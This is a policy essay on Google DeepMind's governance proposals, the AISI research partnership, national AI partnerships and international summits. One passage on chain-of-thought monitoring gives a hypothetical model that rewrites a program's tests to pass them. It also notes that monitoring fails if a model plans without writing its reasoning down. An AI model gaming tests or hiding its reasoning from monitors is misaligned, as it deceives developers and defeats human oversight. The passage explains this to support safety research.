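The obvious objection to FARO is that the companies it regulates would pay for it, provide much of its expertise and sit on its board. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) was especially concerned that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that duty might hesitate to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete.

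FINRA's record gives some support to this worry. Kahn cites research by SLCG Economic Consulting on FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA didn't use the label in the first year, although SLCG had found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. This doesn't prove favouritism, because SLCG advises securities litigation firms and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. But it does show that an industry-funded regulator may not use a power it has been given.

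Walker responded to similar criticism in a July interview on Frazier's podcast. He said that FARO should learn from earlier bodies' mistakes when choosing its board and incentives. He argued that standards have to change as quickly as the technology, which requires people working at "the cutting edge". FARO would also add to testing by classified government agencies and national laboratories, without replacing it.

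His point about expertise is right, but it isn't a reason to give companies seats on the board. Google's own plan would let FARO pay market salaries, so it could hire experienced engineers from the industry while independent directors made the decisions. Gondwe proposed a similar arrangement, with a public-interest majority on the board, funding that companies couldn't control, and limits on staff moving between FARO and its members. He also wanted public summaries of the audits, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. Those exceptions would address Google's reasonable fear of exposing weaknesses to attackers, without keeping every failure secret.

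### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In August 2026, employees at Google DeepMind raised a similar concern about independence inside the company. The responsibility team was due to move in early September from the laboratory to global affairs, Walker's division, which handles Google's lobbying. The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

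The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. Some team members feared the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the people developing Gemini, Google's main family of models. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Several asked to join research teams staying at DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES also reported internal concern that the team would be less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

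Google replied that many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Closer coordination could plausibly help, since people who test models and people who test products can learn from each other, but the reply did not address the staff's worries about access and independence.

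The timing made those worries more serious, because a safety team is most likely to face pressure when a release is already late. In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of employees to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that by early August Google's next flagship model was months behind its June target.

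Whether the move weakened Google's safeguards depends partly on what power the team had before. Moving the team into a lobbying division could matter a great deal if its members had been able to block a release. If they could only advise, it matters more whether the people who decide on releases still listen to them. Google's framework doesn't identify those people, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had the power to block a release.

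## International coordination and partnerships with governments

Companies sell the same AI model worldwide, but Google's framework covers only Google, and FARO would apply in only one country. Larter raised this problem in 2023, when he told the Communications and Digital Committee that AI "presents risks that transcend borders". He wanted countries to make the key parts of their rules "interoperable".

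Rules are interoperable when a company can use the work it did for one regulator to meet another's requirements, even though the two countries have different laws. Suppose Britain and Canada both require a cyber test before release. A developer sends its model 200 requests for help with an attack, and the model helps with 6 of them, or 3%. Britain allows up to 5% and Canada up to 2%. Both regulators accept the test method, so the developer runs the test only once, but it can release the model only in Britain.

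The two countries in this invented example agree on what counts as evidence but not on how much risk to accept. An agreement on evidence is much easier to negotiate than a common limit, and it saves money for a company like Microsoft that sells almost everywhere. But a flaw in the shared test misleads every government relying on it.

Larter thought Britain could lead this work as it had led on international financial regulation. In banking, regulators agree on common capital rules through a committee in Basel, and each country writes them into its own law, so a bank faces broadly similar requirements wherever it operates. But many banks that met those rules in 2007 turned out a year later to have far too little capital.

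He expected the new British and American safety institutes, along with the G7, to take the work forward. Larter had praised President Biden's executive order on AI to the peers as an "integrated strategy", but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Dunn recounted in *The silent coup* (2026). The US institute has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and still brings together safety institutes from different countries, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

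### His position in 2026

In India in February 2026, an interviewer asked Larter whether regulatory convergence was desirable or whether to expect countries to go their own ways. He saw "convergence in certain places", according to Infinity Compliance. He said the EU had moved first and gone a little further than others, while the United States was taking a different approach, with California and New York now regulating frontier models.

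This is a fair description, but he didn't say whether he still wanted more convergence, as he plainly did in 2023. The change may be due to his new employer, or just to the fact that by 2026 there were laws to describe. If anything, interoperability had become more useful, because a developer now had to satisfy the EU, California and New York.

The interviewer also asked which parts of the international AI summits were best at turning promises into policy. Larter didn't name any. He said regular global discussion was "really important" and that he was pleased Switzerland and then the United Arab Emirates would continue the series.

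He could have pointed to the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release models they couldn't keep below them. The results have been mixed. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that several signatories still haven't published the safety frameworks they promised. Even so, specific promises let outsiders see who has broken them, which they couldn't do from regular discussion alone.

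### The research agreement with AISI

While at Microsoft, Larter recommended working with safety institutes. At Google DeepMind, he and William Isaac announced a memorandum of understanding on research with one such institute, AISI, on 11 December 2025. AISI had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023.

Testing shows what a particular model can do, while the new research is meant to produce methods and knowledge that also help with later models. Isaac and Larter listed joint publications, technical discussions, and shared access to Google DeepMind's models, data and ideas. They described three areas of work.

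One is monitoring a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another model can read those steps for signs of trouble. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program so it passes its tests. The model writes that changing the tests would be easier, then changes them. A monitor reading that reasoning would probably catch the cheating, which it might miss if it saw only the finished program. The method fails if a model can plan the same thing without writing it down. Researchers from Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations had called it a "fragile" opportunity in the title of an earlier joint paper.

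Another area is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions but harms the user's wellbeing. For example, a lonely person might ask a chatbot to talk every evening and gradually stop seeing friends. The third area is the economy. Researchers will simulate real working tasks, have experts check and score them, and sort them by features such as complexity. They hope this will help predict how AI affects jobs.

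The UK AI Security Institute's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, lists only the reasoning and economic work. It calls these "initial" areas, so the social and emotional research may come later.

Neither announcement gives AISI the power to delay a release, requires Google to fix what AISI finds, or requires AISI to publish its results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AISI, set out more detailed terms in a wider agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Under this agreement, Google is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the text doesn't define "priority". The agreement lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. If Google gave AISI too little time with a model, AISI could complain but couldn't use the agreement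 to demand more.

A voluntary arrangement can still be useful. Engineers may explain more to research partners than to inspectors, and AISI doesn't have to wait for Parliament to pass a law. But its access is least secure when a test might delay an important product, which is also when access matters most.

### National partnerships

The wider British agreement also covers science, schools and public services. Larter and three colleagues called the partnership a "blueprint for other countries" in their December 2025 post. Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to its research models and planned a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. It also agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google's cloud business.

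One tool, Extract, was already on trial. It uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data. Converting a document can take a person up to two hours, and Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Extract would do it in 40 seconds. They didn't say how often it makes mistakes or how long staff would need to check its work, and both affect how much time a council would save.

Google DeepMind announced a similar partnership with India during the Delhi summit in February 2026. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) described work with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government body that funds science. Indian researchers would get access to AlphaGenome, which helps predict the effects of DNA mutations, and AI Co-scientist, a system of AI agents that assists with research. The company also promised training,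 mentorship and an AI assistant for school pupils. Larter didn't sign this post, although his team runs the partnerships programme.

A much smaller part of the work was a $50,000 grant to IIT Bombay, an engineering university. Its researchers will use Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, to process health policy documents in Indian languages and build an "India-Centric Trait Database", according to Infinity Compliance. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, separately gave $2 million to help found a language technology centre at the same university.

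In a podcast interview at the summit, Larter said he wanted Google's products to be useful in whatever language people speak. He called this "the right thing to do" and said it also made sense "from a business perspective", according to The American Bazaar. This language work also matters for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil.

In the same interview, he argued that governments should be "right at the forefront" of using AI themselves. He also linked working with governments to helping them understand and manage the technology. He appears to believe that officials will govern AI better if they use it.

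That is partly true. An official who has seen a chatbot invent a court case will probably write better rules for chatbots in courts. But using Gemini to summarise emails won't show anyone whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. To find that out, a government needs specialists with deep access to the model, as AISI has, and it can have them without buying Gemini for every ministry.

### Advising governments while selling to them

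The Ditchley Foundation describes Larter's job as covering both partnerships and regulation, so the same people may help a ministry adopt Gemini and advise it on the rules for Gemini.

There is a real case for this, because the companies know things about unreleased models that no regulator could work out alone, and governments have often known very little. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who worked in Downing Street, told Dunn that he had warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could carry somebody else's politics. The response was, "What's AI?" A former DSIT adviser complained that staff couldn't use the AI tools they were supposed to be writing policy for.

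Dunn's reporting also shows the danger. In November 2024, Hassabis told the British cabinet that AI could bring economic growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Simon Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, recalled ministers thinking "this is the thing that could deliver". Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who advised the government on AI, had already warned that savings would require a "hard and painful" rebuilding of parts of the state. The company stood to gain from the ministers' enthusiasm, though nothing in Dunn's account suggests that Hassabis misled anyone or that Larter was involved.

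*Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that when public institutions adopt foreign AI services, their spending "entrenches the dependencies" that Britain should be trying to reduce. Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership* criticises a series of government deals with American companies, including one with Google Cloud to train civil servants and extend its services across public institutions. Shehadi's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the government itself was talking about reducing "over-dependency".

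Dependence can weaken regulation even if nobody lobbies. Suppose 200 councils rely on Extract, and AISI finds a serious flaw in the Gemini model behind it. Withdrawing the model would disrupt planning in all of them, so ministers would have a reason to wait. DSIT would be in an especially awkward position because it both promotes AI in public services and is responsible for AISI.

The British agreement partly deals with this. Taking part gives Google no advantage in bidding for contracts, and neither side has any "intent" to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in procurement. These terms could prevent an unfair tender, but they don't stop Google from influencing policy or make it easier for a council to change supplier later.

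Few countries could avoid dependence altogether by building everything themselves. Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it relies on foreign technology, uses several suppliers, and requires interoperability in its contracts. This would apply Larter's 2023 idea to purchasing. If the councils could move their data and working methods to another model within a month, ministers would find it much easier to act on AISI's warning.

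In Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a podcast from Carnegie India, the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran thought discussions about access to models might have to take place between governments rather than between a company and a country, because two countries have most of the strongest models. This is a good criticism of national partnerships, since Google can offer India access to a model but can't promise that the US government will always allow it.

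### The Delhi summit and American opposition

The US government is also the biggest obstacle to the coordination Larter wants. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the American delegation told the summit in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said governance "must be local" because people's needs differ.

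This argument is good for a school chatbot, which should suit the children who use it, but much weaker for cyberattacks. Somebody in Brazil could use an American model to attack a hospital in Poland, and Polish rules might do little to change how the developer protects its model.

Kratsios's position is compatible with a modest version of Larter's plan, since two national regulators can accept the same test without a global body. Kratsios also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. The United States signed the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. Brookings saw this as a possible sign that Washington would accept voluntary cooperation.

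Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less impressed, calling the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She said American support showed its agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Both readings are plausible. The United States may well cooperate on test methods while refusing any agreement that could stop an American company from releasing a model.

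People also disagree about whether the summit neglected safety. IAPS points out that the declaration didn't mention frontier AI. The companies' new commitments to share information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages were far less demanding than the ones they had made in Seoul.

Ravindran, who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejected this criticism. He said that opening with existential risk would have been the wrong approach in countries where AI could improve basic healthcare and education. His group produced a guidance note endorsed by 22 countries and planned the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and other safety resources. He admitted that the Commons lacked the money to develop new tools, and that two companies had refused to sign the summit's commitments.

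Singh and Ravindran also discussed his estimate that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related subjects. But he also counted sessions on access and cross-border collaboration, so the figure doesn't show how many events were about safety.

Much of the dispute is about what "safety" means. Checking that a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Hindi is safety work, and earlier summits had paid too little attention to it. On severe risks from frontier models, which are Larter's speciality, IAPS has the better case. Larter called it "great" that the series had "broadened out slightly" and also welcomed the attention to standard tests for risks, without taking a side in the dispute.

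### After the US-China summit

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails", but they signed nothing, The Next Web reported in *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought China had reason to want an agreement because American companies might build powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. The contributor expected China to be interested in practices for preventing misuse, avoiding escalation after a cyberattack and communicating in a crisis.

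That would be quite different from Larter's interoperable rules, which depend on regulators trusting each other's evidence. Britain and Australia trust each other enough to try. They signed an agreement the same month to share information about AI risks and the best ways to test models, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The United States and China would probably not accept each other's test results, but they could still agree on whom to call if an AI agent attacks a power grid.

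In a Lawfare podcast on 2 June, *Governing the Frontier with Owen Larter of Google DeepMind* (Frazier and Larter, 2026), Larter discussed international coordination after the Beijing summit. He and Frazier also talked about policy-making inside AI companies and the need for more people trained in AI policy. Lawfare's summary doesn't show whether he expects the US-China talks to succeed, or how Google DeepMind settles disagreements between its safety and commercial staff.
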